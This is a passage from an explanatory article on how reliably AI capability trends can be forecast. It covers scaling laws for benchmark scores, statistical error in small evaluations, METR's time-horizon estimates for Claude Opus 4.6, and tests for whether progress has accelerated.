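which has the same form as OpenAI's HumanEval formula. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. On twelve benchmarks, the law missed the accuracy of larger models by an average of two percentage points. They report that it extrapolated better than a two-step fit on the same data.

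Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a single step and found it less robust. The results may differ because of the number of parameters. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a formula with seven parameters to 16 finished models, and on one task the fitted curve did not depend on model size. Krajewski and colleagues estimated only two parameters per benchmark and had many more runs. But their targets used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, so their result doesn't show that a direct law would work when extrapolating as far as the Llama 3 and GPT-4 forecasts did.

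### Tasks that don't follow a simple curve

The successes above cover a few benchmarks that researchers had reason to think predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 tasks in an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They asked how often the score y follows a simple curve such as

y = a·e^(c·x) + b,

where x measures how well a model predicts held-out text. They found close fits on 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the tasks into six categories.

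| Category | What happens to the score as models get better at predicting text |
|---|---|
| Predictable (18 tasks) | It improves along a simple curve |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then rises steeply, as a sigmoid does |

The 39% measures how often one family of curves fits, not how often forecasts succeed. A breakthrough task follows a sigmoid, which the two-step method can fit if some of the small models are already on the rising part. A score can also appear to have no trend because the models are too weak or too similar. Still, a forecaster who picks a benchmark without checking its curve has no reason to expect the accuracy of the Llama 3 forecast. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average over a set of tasks, which is smoother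 than most individual scores but doesn't show how well a model will do on any one task.

The curve also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on several collections of text, including C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, the models trained on these two collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on a collection of code, the curves separated, and C4 appeared to be much better training data. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching the loss measurement from C4 to code changed which training data looked better, from RedPajama to C4.

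A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code, which lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily improving its conversation. A model trained on C4 that reaches the same loss on code may therefore be stronger at everything else. Both plots show the same models and task scores, and only the models' horizontal positions differ.

Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared ten tasks that appear both in this study and in one by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and rose steadily in the other, but the studies used different numbers of answer options. BoolQ showed no visible trend in the study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, and a clearer one in the study with a wider range, just as a wider spread of release dates makes a slope more precise. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded another task, SIQA, because one version of the testing software marked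 the wrong answers as correct. An irregular curve can therefore result from the model, the range of models or the test.

A trend can also reverse beyond the range of the data. The Inverse Scaling Prize contest collected tasks on which larger models did worse. In one of them, hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision when a bad bet paid off or a good one lost. Among the smaller models in OpenAI's comparison, accuracy fell with scale. Extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Researchers call this pattern U-shaped scaling. Mid-sized models may learn to judge a bet by its outcome before larger ones learn to calculate its expected value.

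### The wrong answers matter too

Even when loss falls smoothly, multiple-choice accuracy can be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through each stage of the scoring. A model first gives a probability to the text of the correct option. Evaluators then divide this by the total probability of all the available options:

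share of the correct option = p(correct) / Σ p(option).

Finally, they mark the answer as correct if this share is larger than that of any other option.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. If it divides the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so a curve that takes only this loss as input gives the same prediction for both.

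Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct option's probability by the total for all the options, only 40% of questions exceeded 0.75, and converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, a graded metric that had removed some apparent jumps in ability, did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

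Larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 0.010 and the most probable wrong option 0.008, while a larger model gives them 0.020 and 0.025. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because accuracy depends on whether any wrong option in a question is more probable than the right one. The average probability of wrong options isn't enough to predict that.

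One remedy is to use a loss that includes the wrong options, but when Bhagia and colleagues tried this, their final forecasts were on average worse than with the simpler loss. The conversion from loss to accuracy did become more reliable, with its average error falling from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the new loss varied so little that small errors in predicting it led to large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, an error of 4.7% in predicting the 13-billion-parameter model's loss became an error of 19.5% in its score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they don't know whether such curves would extrapolate. At any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong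 ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

### When the power law itself is uncertain

Loss is the easier quantity to predict, but teams have disagreed about its power laws too. The best-known dispute is over how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more data. If loss follows A/N^α + B/D^β + E and compute is 6·N·D, the loss is lowest when

N grows as C^(β/(α + β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α + β)).

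In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.73, which leaves an exponent of 0.27 for data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated both exponents at about 0.5. With 10,000 times the compute, the OpenAI exponents imply a model 830 times as large trained on 12 times as much data, while the DeepMind exponents imply increasing both 100-fold. Developers who followed the earlier rule trained large models on too little text.

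*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Porian and colleagues traced this dispute to choices in the method. The two teams differed on whether to count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training, and how to tune the training settings at each size. These choices matter most in small models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with 512 numbers for each takes about 26 million parameters, more than half of a 40-million-parameter model. In a very large model, the embedding is a tiny fraction of the total. Counting it therefore moves the smallest models much further along the horizontal axis than the largest, which changes the slope.

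A small change in an exponent can greatly change a long extrapolation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the best number of training tokens for a budget of C operations as 0.29·C^0.53, and reports that extrapolating its fit to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations gives 16.55 trillion. The printed constants give only 10.5 trillion. An exponent of 0.538 would account for the whole difference. Such an error was tolerable for Meta's purposes because the loss hardly changes near the best split between model size and data, and the curve was even flatter at larger budgets. The same error would matter more in a forecast that depends directly on the exponent.

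The confidence intervals on the exponents can also be wrong. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data from one of Hoffmann's graphs, repeated one of the fits, and found the published intervals implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably used fewer than 500. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, this implies that the published intervals were about 35 times too narrow.

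*(Mis)fitting Scaling Laws*, a 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, found that these problems were common. Lourie, Hu and Cho summarise it as showing that scaling laws are difficult to reproduce and sensitive to the formula, training setup, data collection and fitting algorithm. Li and colleagues also judged laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable.

A more flexible formula can fit curves that change slope. Caballero and colleagues proposed broken power laws, which join several power laws smoothly. With one break, the formula is

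Q = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

The exponent is c₀ well before the break and c₀ + c₁ well after it, d is the compute at which the break occurs, and f determines how gradual it is. The formula has six parameters, and each further break adds three. Unlike an ordinary power law, it can describe a score that changes direction. But if the break lies far beyond the largest model in the fit, C/d is close to zero for every point, so the bracket is close to one and the data contain almost no information about d or c₁. The extra parameters therefore do little to predict a break beyond the range of the data, though they help to describe one within it.

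Krajewski and colleagues compared the broken law with their simpler two-parameter law on the same held-out models. Each law had the smaller error on six of the twelve benchmarks, but the average error was 2.5 points for the broken law and 2.0 for the simple one. The extra parameters cut the error from 2.6 points to 0.4 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but raised it from 1.9 to 5.6 on ARC-Easy. A forecaster would need to know in advance which benchmarks have a break, and the averages give no reason to use the broken law by default.

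### Better small runs and learned forecasts

In 2026, Lourie and colleagues ran experiments that suggest a more hopeful explanation, that small models had seemed unreliable because researchers tried too few combinations of training settings. They fitted a power law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million, varying how many combinations they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they saw no power law, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

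Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. About 8% of random settings came within a small margin of the best loss for the 4-million-parameter model, compared with 28% for the 134-million-parameter model. If researchers try four settings at each size, they have a 28% chance of finding one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The small model will then usually look worse than it could, which makes improvement with scale look too steep. Trying 64 settings raises both chances above 99%.

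The method of counting parameters, one suspected cause of the Kaplan–Hoffmann dispute, made little difference in these experiments. Small runs also take so little compute that researchers can do hundreds of them. If data grows with model size, a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Tuning didn't make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied wildly. As compute grows, the other terms shrink towards zero, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimate of that constant. Nobody can estimate it well until the curve begins to flatten. METR had the same difficulty with the ceiling of a logistic curve.

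Whether two model designs are fitted with separate irreducible losses or a shared one can change which is predicted to do better at large sizes. In one comparison, the designs differed in where they placed the normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range. With separate irreducible losses, the fitted curves crossed, so the design that did worse at every tested size was predicted to do better eventually, but with a shared irreducible loss it was always predicted to do worse. Lourie and colleagues chose the design that did better near the tested sizes and was easier to tune, and did not rely on either curve's predictions far beyond those sizes.

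They also avoid predicting task scores. They assume that models with equal loss on the same training data have equal capabilities, so a design that lowers the loss with less compute is better whatever those capabilities turn out to be. This helps in choosing a design, but not in forecasting when a model will pass a particular test. The reasoning also fails when the training data changes, and not everyone accepts a strong form of the assumption. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks.

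Another approach is to learn the shape of the curves from past training runs instead of choosing a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the scores over the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve fitted separately to each task, even though the logistic curve had the advantage of using the run's true future loss. When the researchers used the forecasts to pick the better of two runs, the network was right 77% of the time and the logistic curve 64%.

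The network also gives usable intervals. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores, a large improvement on fitted laws that give no interval or one far too narrow. The network also worked on model families it had not seen in training. On those families, the errors of the logistic curve and the broken power law were about four times as large as on familiar ones.

However, a version of the network that saw only the run's early scores, and no losses, achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the benefit comes from applying a flexible model to the scores of the run in progress. A company can use this to decide whether to continue a run, but only after paying for a fifth of the training. A model that nobody has begun to train has no early scores to use. The test also covered only classification tasks, not programming or the long tasks that METR measures.

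For tasks on which small models score near zero, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to the questions. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that solve nothing without it. The method fits accuracy as a function of compute and hints, then sets the hints to zero to forecast a larger model's ordinary score. In one case, a standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10²² operations. Hints produce a measurable trend where the plain scores have none, as fine-tuning did in the experiments by Snell and colleagues. The forecast still depends on help and scale trading off in the same way in larger models.

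Most of these forecasts are for models that have finished only their main training on text. Developers then train them further, and an effect of this training on a small model may not appear in a large one. When Meta added the training questions from a school maths benchmark at the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved by 24% on that benchmark's held-out questions, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. A forecast that assumed the same gain for the large model would have been too high, even if it had correctly predicted that model's score before the extra training.

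People outside the companies have fewer options. As *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out, most of the methods need either a family of models that differ only in scale or useful scores from a large population of models. Evaluators who can test only finished products usually have neither for the newest systems, so they have to go back to fitting a few noisy scores against release dates.

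## How uncertain a single model's score is

Each point on a capability plot has its own error, regardless of the trend line fitted to the plot. Another set of equally suitable tasks would have given the same model a different score. A time horizon also depends on the curve used to convert passes and failures into a task length, and on how accurately evaluators estimate the time people need for each task.

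### Sampling error on a small test

When a model solves a share p of N independent tasks, the standard error of p, the typical size of its chance error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N).

At a score of 50%, the standard error (SE) is 5 percentage points on a 100-task test and 11 on a 20-task test. Evaluators usually report a 95% interval of p ± 1.96·SE, where p is the score. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

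Many demanding tests are too small for this. AIME has 15 maths problems, for example, and MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates. The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on smaller ones. The formula fails most visibly when scores are near 0% or 100%.

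| Correct answers out of 20 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The Wilson interval contains every true success rate at which the observed score would be unsurprising. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or a simple Bayesian interval. The bootstrap did badly on small tests. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every resample also contains 20 correct answers, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

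These formulas also assume that the tasks are independent. If several questions concern the same passage of text, a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. With groups of m questions and a correlation of r between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)·r. For 100 questions in groups of five, a correlation of 0.5 triples the variance and widens the interval from ±10 points to ±17. The standard statistical correction for such groups also gave unreliable intervals on small tests in the simulations.

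Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. METR typically runs each model about eight times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time if the attempts were independent and their success rates depended only on task length. In METR's data, this happens 83% of the time. In the extreme case where it always happens, 800 attempts at 100 tasks provide only 100 independent results, and the true interval at a 50% score is ±10 points instead of the ±3.5 that the formula gives for 800.

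### How METR gets to 12 hours

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which runs from less than a day's work to more than one and a half working weeks. In a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry explains how METR calculates the figure and how much it changes under other reasonable methods.

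For each model, METR chooses the horizon h and the steepness β that maximise

log-likelihood = Σ w·[S·log p + (1 − S)·log(1 − p)].

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the share of attempts that succeeded, p is the success rate that the logistic curve predicts for a task of that length, and w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. The fitted curve then gives the horizon for any success rate q:

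h_q = h·(1/q − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

This version of the formula uses the natural logarithm of task length. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which makes β about 0.59, or 0.41 per doubling of task length. The average on METR's original tasks was 0.6 per doubling, so the curve for Opus 4.6 is unusually shallow.

Only tasks near the horizon tell evaluators much about where it is, because results on far shorter or longer tasks are nearly certain beforehand. If the steepness is known, the standard error of the horizon, in doublings, is

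SE = 1 / (β·√(Σ p(1 − p))).

Suppose METR's 228 tasks were independent and evenly spread over the 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours, with about 13 per doubling. If β is 0.6 per doubling, the sum is about 22 and the standard error is 0.35 doublings, so the 95% interval extends by a factor of 1.6 in each direction. Similar tasks within families would widen the interval, and METR's actual intervals often extend by a factor of two each way. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends by a factor of 2.3 downwards and 5.5 upwards.

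### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also included a penalty on β². Statisticians often use such penalties to prevent extreme estimates, but this one made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve means a longer 50% horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of two-hour tasks and the curve pivots around that point. The curve falls to 50% at 7 hours if its steepness is 0.6 per doubling of task length, and at 13 hours if its steepness is 0.4. For a weak model, the 50% point lies among tasks shorter than the pivot, so a shallower curve makes the horizon shorter.

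Removing the mistaken penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had lengthened strong models' horizons and shortened weak models' horizons, so it had also exaggerated the growth between them.

Real failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. A logistic curve steep enough to match the results on long tasks predicts almost certain success on short ones. If it predicts a 99.9% chance of success on a task, a failure there lowers the log-likelihood about ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

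Barry measured the effect by changing every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours.

Several other curves are less sensitive to such slips. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, on the reasoning that people also fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 tries. In another, the predicted success rate approaches 100% much more slowly as tasks get shorter. A fit can also minimise squared error instead of maximising likelihood, which limits the effect of any one unexpected result. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on unseen task families uses the same steepness for every model, and it gives Opus 4.6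 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

### A few tasks can decide the result

Removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, changes most models' estimated 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems, all public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100, 100, 86 and 100% of attempts, compared with 0, 25, 25 and 50% for Opus 4.5.

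Training on published tasks could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems. Barry suspects that the result shows how much a few tasks can move the estimate. If so, neither figure is the correct one, because a suite with fewer optimisation tasks would have been just as reasonable.

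Tasks were even scarcer in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, which is seven per doubling. If tasks were that sparse on both sides of a model's horizon, the rough calculation above would give an interval extending a factor of 1.9 in each direction, even with independent tasks and a known steepness.

The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was estimated at 59 minutes. That seems low, because the model solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. The estimate was low because the model solved none of the six or so tasks between two and four hours long, which lowered the whole curve. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the post speculates that Anthropic had avoided training its models in that skill for safety reasons. If so, the low estimate reflects the subject of a few tasks more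 than their length.

It also points out that a developer could lengthen its models' horizons by training on the kinds of task known to be in this range. This could happen unintentionally, since cybersecurity and machine learning are commercially useful. Sampling formulas don't cover this error, because they treat the tasks as a random draw from the work people care about.

The post goes too far in suggesting that the logistic curve practically guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee replied with a cruder curve that gave much larger error bars but still showed exponential growth in horizons. Another commenter had estimated success rates using only tasks near each length and got a similar result. The intervals were wider than the logistic curve's because the logistic curve also uses evidence from much shorter or longer tasks.

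A better objection from the comments is that large differences in time horizon come from small differences in the underlying scores. Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the whole suite, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, yet the horizon for Opus 4.5 was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. This is to be expected if the tasks are spread evenly over 17 doublings, because each doubling of the horizon then adds only about six points to the score, or roughly ten tasks out of 170.

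### How long people take

METR calculates its interval as if the human time for each task were exact. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead. Barry estimated the noise in the measured times by comparing successful attempts at the same task, and the noise in the experts' estimates by comparing them with the times people later achieved. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging four attempts at a task would narrow the factor of three to about 1.7.

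Such errors don't cancel out at the long end of the suite. Suppose that 20 tasks truly take 8 hours and five take 32, and that a tenth of the estimates are four times too high and another tenth are four times too low. About six tasks will then be labeled as 32 hours, and two of those will really be 8-hour tasks. A model that solves those two gets credit for a longer horizon than it has.

Barry estimated the size of this bias with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). This method adds noise to the human times, refits the horizons, and measures how much they change as the noise grows, then extrapolates back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contain lengthened the 50% horizon by a little under 60% on average. Dividing the original 12 hours by the same factor gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

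| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks only | Private tasks, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, steepness fitted to each model | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Same, with a 99.5% ceiling on success | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | about 7 h | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, one steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | about 5 h 45 min | 5 h 36 min |

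The correction brings the three curves much closer together, which suggests that some of their disagreement came from noise in the human times. But the correction also extrapolates beyond the data, and individual simulations with doubled noise ranged from no change in the horizon to an increase of 150%. Barry can't rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, shortened recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%. Opus 4.6's horizon is still above ten hours after this change, but that estimate comes entirely from extending the curve, because no task in the capped data is longer than eight hours.

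Every change in the table shortens the horizon, but the table alone doesn't show that the true value is nearer 6 hours than 12. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raised horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. If that adjustment applied to Opus 4.6 and could be multiplied with Barry's, the corrected 7 hours 38 minutes would rise to between 10 and 11 hours.

METR's intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, and Moss left it out too. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals widened by 14%, so METR's very wide interval for Opus 4.6 is probably still somewhat too narrow.

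### At the edge of the task suite

All these problems affect Opus 4.6 more than earlier models. It was the only model whose 50% horizon became substantially shorter after correcting the results on easy tasks. Noise in the human times made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, and no other model's horizon fell by close to 40% when the public tasks were removed.

The reason is that Opus 4.6 was close to saturating the suite, which has no task longer than about 30 hours. To locate a 50% horizon, evaluators need some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Cotra reports that METR had 19 tasks it thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and never solved the other five.

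A horizon at the very end of the suite has tasks on only one side. In the earlier calculation with 228 evenly spaced tasks, this widens the interval from a factor of 1.6 in each direction to 2.0, even if the steepness of the curve is known. If the steepness also has to be estimated, the factor becomes 2.9. Estimating the steepness makes almost no difference in the middle of the suite, because results on both sides constrain the 50% point. At the edge, a shallow curve with a distant 50% point can fit about as well as a steep curve with a near one. This is probably part of why using one steepness for all models changes the estimate for Opus 4.6 so much.

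It also helps explain why the interval extends further upwards than downwards. If the failures on long tasks were concentrated in three of the 80 or so task families, about 5% of METR's bootstrap samples would contain none of them. Those samples would have no evidence of where the model's ability ends, so the fitted horizon could be extremely long.

METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in an interview for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, the figure before METR corrected the penalty, to something like 8 or 20 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

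Longer tasks would fix the statistical problem, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. In METR's original study, only about half of the human attempts at the longer task groups succeeded. At that success rate, four successful attempts at one such task could cost around $64,000, and METR would have to find experienced programmers willing to spend a month on it.

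METR had already enlarged its suite in January, but in its February 2026 progress report it described even the new version as nearly saturated. In May, METR added the last point to its original chart, for Claude Mythos. The new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November extended the measurable range, though in their title they still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

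### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

Nguyen and Fithian looked for a different kind of error. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t).

Here α is an AI model's ability, and f is a spline that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The spline can curve but never decreases. All models share the same spline, which keeps the number of extra parameters small. METR had previously tried fitting a separate spline to each model, but those splines predicted performance on new tasks no better than the simpler curve did.

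The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A second version lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and accounts for task families and for agreement between repeated attempts. On held-out families, both versions had better average scores than METR's shared-steepness curve on all 12 measures of prediction that the researchers tried. Most of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. But for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance,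 and for the strongest models the new curves nearly coincide with the old one. The flat region therefore changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models more than the estimate for Opus 4.6.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well but have partly wrong labels in minutes and hours.

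Extrapolating the trend depends on how difficulty rises with the task lengths used as labels. The suite stops at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If each doubling of task length above 30 hours added only half as much difficulty as before, horizons would double twice as often even if ability kept growing at the same steady rate. If longer tasks became steeply harder instead, horizons would seem to stall.

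### Why the slope changes less than the level

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it always changed doubling times by less than 10%.

To see why, suppose that the true human time for a task is c·t^g, where t is METR's figure and c and g are constants. The same conversion applies to horizons, so

log(true horizon) = log c + g·log(measured horizon).

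The constant c moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If all horizons are too long by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, a forecast date moves by about five months when horizons double every four months. Only g changes the growth rate, because it stretches long times more than short ones. The true doubling time is the measured one divided by g.

METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the error bars on the chart don't show how much of the error the models share. The estimates for two models with similar horizons depend on the same tasks, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 doublings and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25 + 0.25 − 0.40) = 0.32 doublings, compared with 0.71 if the errors were independent. Less of the error cancels between models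 released years apart, since GPT-4's horizon depends on tasks lasting minutes and that of Opus 4.6 on tasks lasting hours. But those two horizons are 7.5 doublings apart, so an error of one doubling in either would change the growth between them by only about 13%.

Only errors that grow with task length could still change the slope. One is the bias from stronger people attempting the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If the people who timed the hours-long tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the minutes-long ones, the true growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5, and the true doubling time would be about 12% shorter.

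Noise in the human times has the opposite effect, because it lengthens mainly the newest models' measured horizons. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and GPT-4's estimate was correct, the growth between them was 6.8 doublings, and the true doubling time is about 10% longer than measured. The same error matters much more over a shorter period. GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about six hours. If that estimate was right, correcting only Opus 4.6's horizon would cut the growth between them from a full doubling to about a third of one.

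## How uncertain the trend's slope is, and whether it has changed

It is harder to tell whether AI progress has accelerated than to estimate its average speed, because an error too small to matter over seven years can create a false speed-up or hide a real one over seven months. Statisticians treat the question of acceleration as a test for a change of slope.

### Testing for a bend

The simplest test adds one term to a straight line:

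y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ).

Here y is the score in doublings, t is the release date and τ is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. If the estimate of c is more than about two standard errors above zero, analysts usually conclude that progress sped up.

A change in slope is much harder to estimate than the slope itself. If the models are evenly spaced in time and the break comes halfway through, each half of the record has half the models and half the time span, so its slope is 2.8 times as uncertain as the slope of a single line fitted to all the models. Taking the difference between the two slopes adds another factor of 1.4, which makes the change four times as uncertain as the overall slope.

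With 12 models over three years and a scatter of 0.5 doublings, the test would detect a rise from two doublings a year to four about 80% of the time, but a rise from two to three only about 30% of the time. Finding no acceleration in a series this short is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

These figures hold only if the analyst fixed the break date in advance. Usually people look at the plot first and put the break where the points seem to bend, which makes false alarms more likely. In a long, evenly spaced series with no real break, trying every date in the middle 70% of the record and keeping the best one raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 18%, roughly the chance of at least one false alarm in four independent tests. Bringing the rate back to 5% requires a threshold of about 2.5 standard errors instead of 2. Choosing between a bend and a sudden jump after seeing the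 data, or choosing among several benchmarks, raises the rate further, and no formula accounts for these choices. The cleanest remedy is to propose a break and then test it on models released later.

The usual test also assumes that each model's error is independent. If the newest models share an error because they attempted the same long tasks, they can all land above the line and look like a bend in the trend. Averaging four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces noise only as much as averaging 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent ones. An analyst can account for shared errors by repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks, rescoring every model on that same set and refitting the whole trend.

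### Which models go on the plot

Many capability plots include only models that beat every earlier one. These models score higher partly because they are better and partly by luck. If four equally good models are released together and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the highest score will be too high by an average of 1.03 × 0.5 = 0.51 doublings, a factor of about 1.4.

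| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the best score, scatter of 0.5 doublings | Average excess, scatter of 1 doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 (factor of 1.2) | 0.56 (1.5) |
| 4 | 0.51 (1.4) | 1.03 (2.0) |
| 8 | 0.71 (1.6) | 1.42 (2.7) |
| 16 | 0.88 (1.8) | 1.77 (3.4) |

When each record is the best of several candidates, the whole line shifts up, but its slope changes only if the number of candidates or the scatter changes. Going from 4 candidates to 16 over two years would add 0.18 doublings a year, and doubling the scatter over the same period with 4 candidates would add 0.26. On a true trend of two doublings a year, these would exaggerate growth by 9% and 13%, far too little to explain a doubling of the rate. The effect is more serious over short periods. If the scatter doubled within six months, as models approached the end of a task suite, it would add half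 a doubling to the one the trend predicts.

The trend in record scores can also steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if no company has sped up. Suppose one company's models gain 14 points a year on some index, while a rival starts five points behind and gains 20. The rival takes the lead after ten months, and the record then rises by 20 points a year instead of 14. If each company improves at a constant rate, a change of leader can only steepen the trend.

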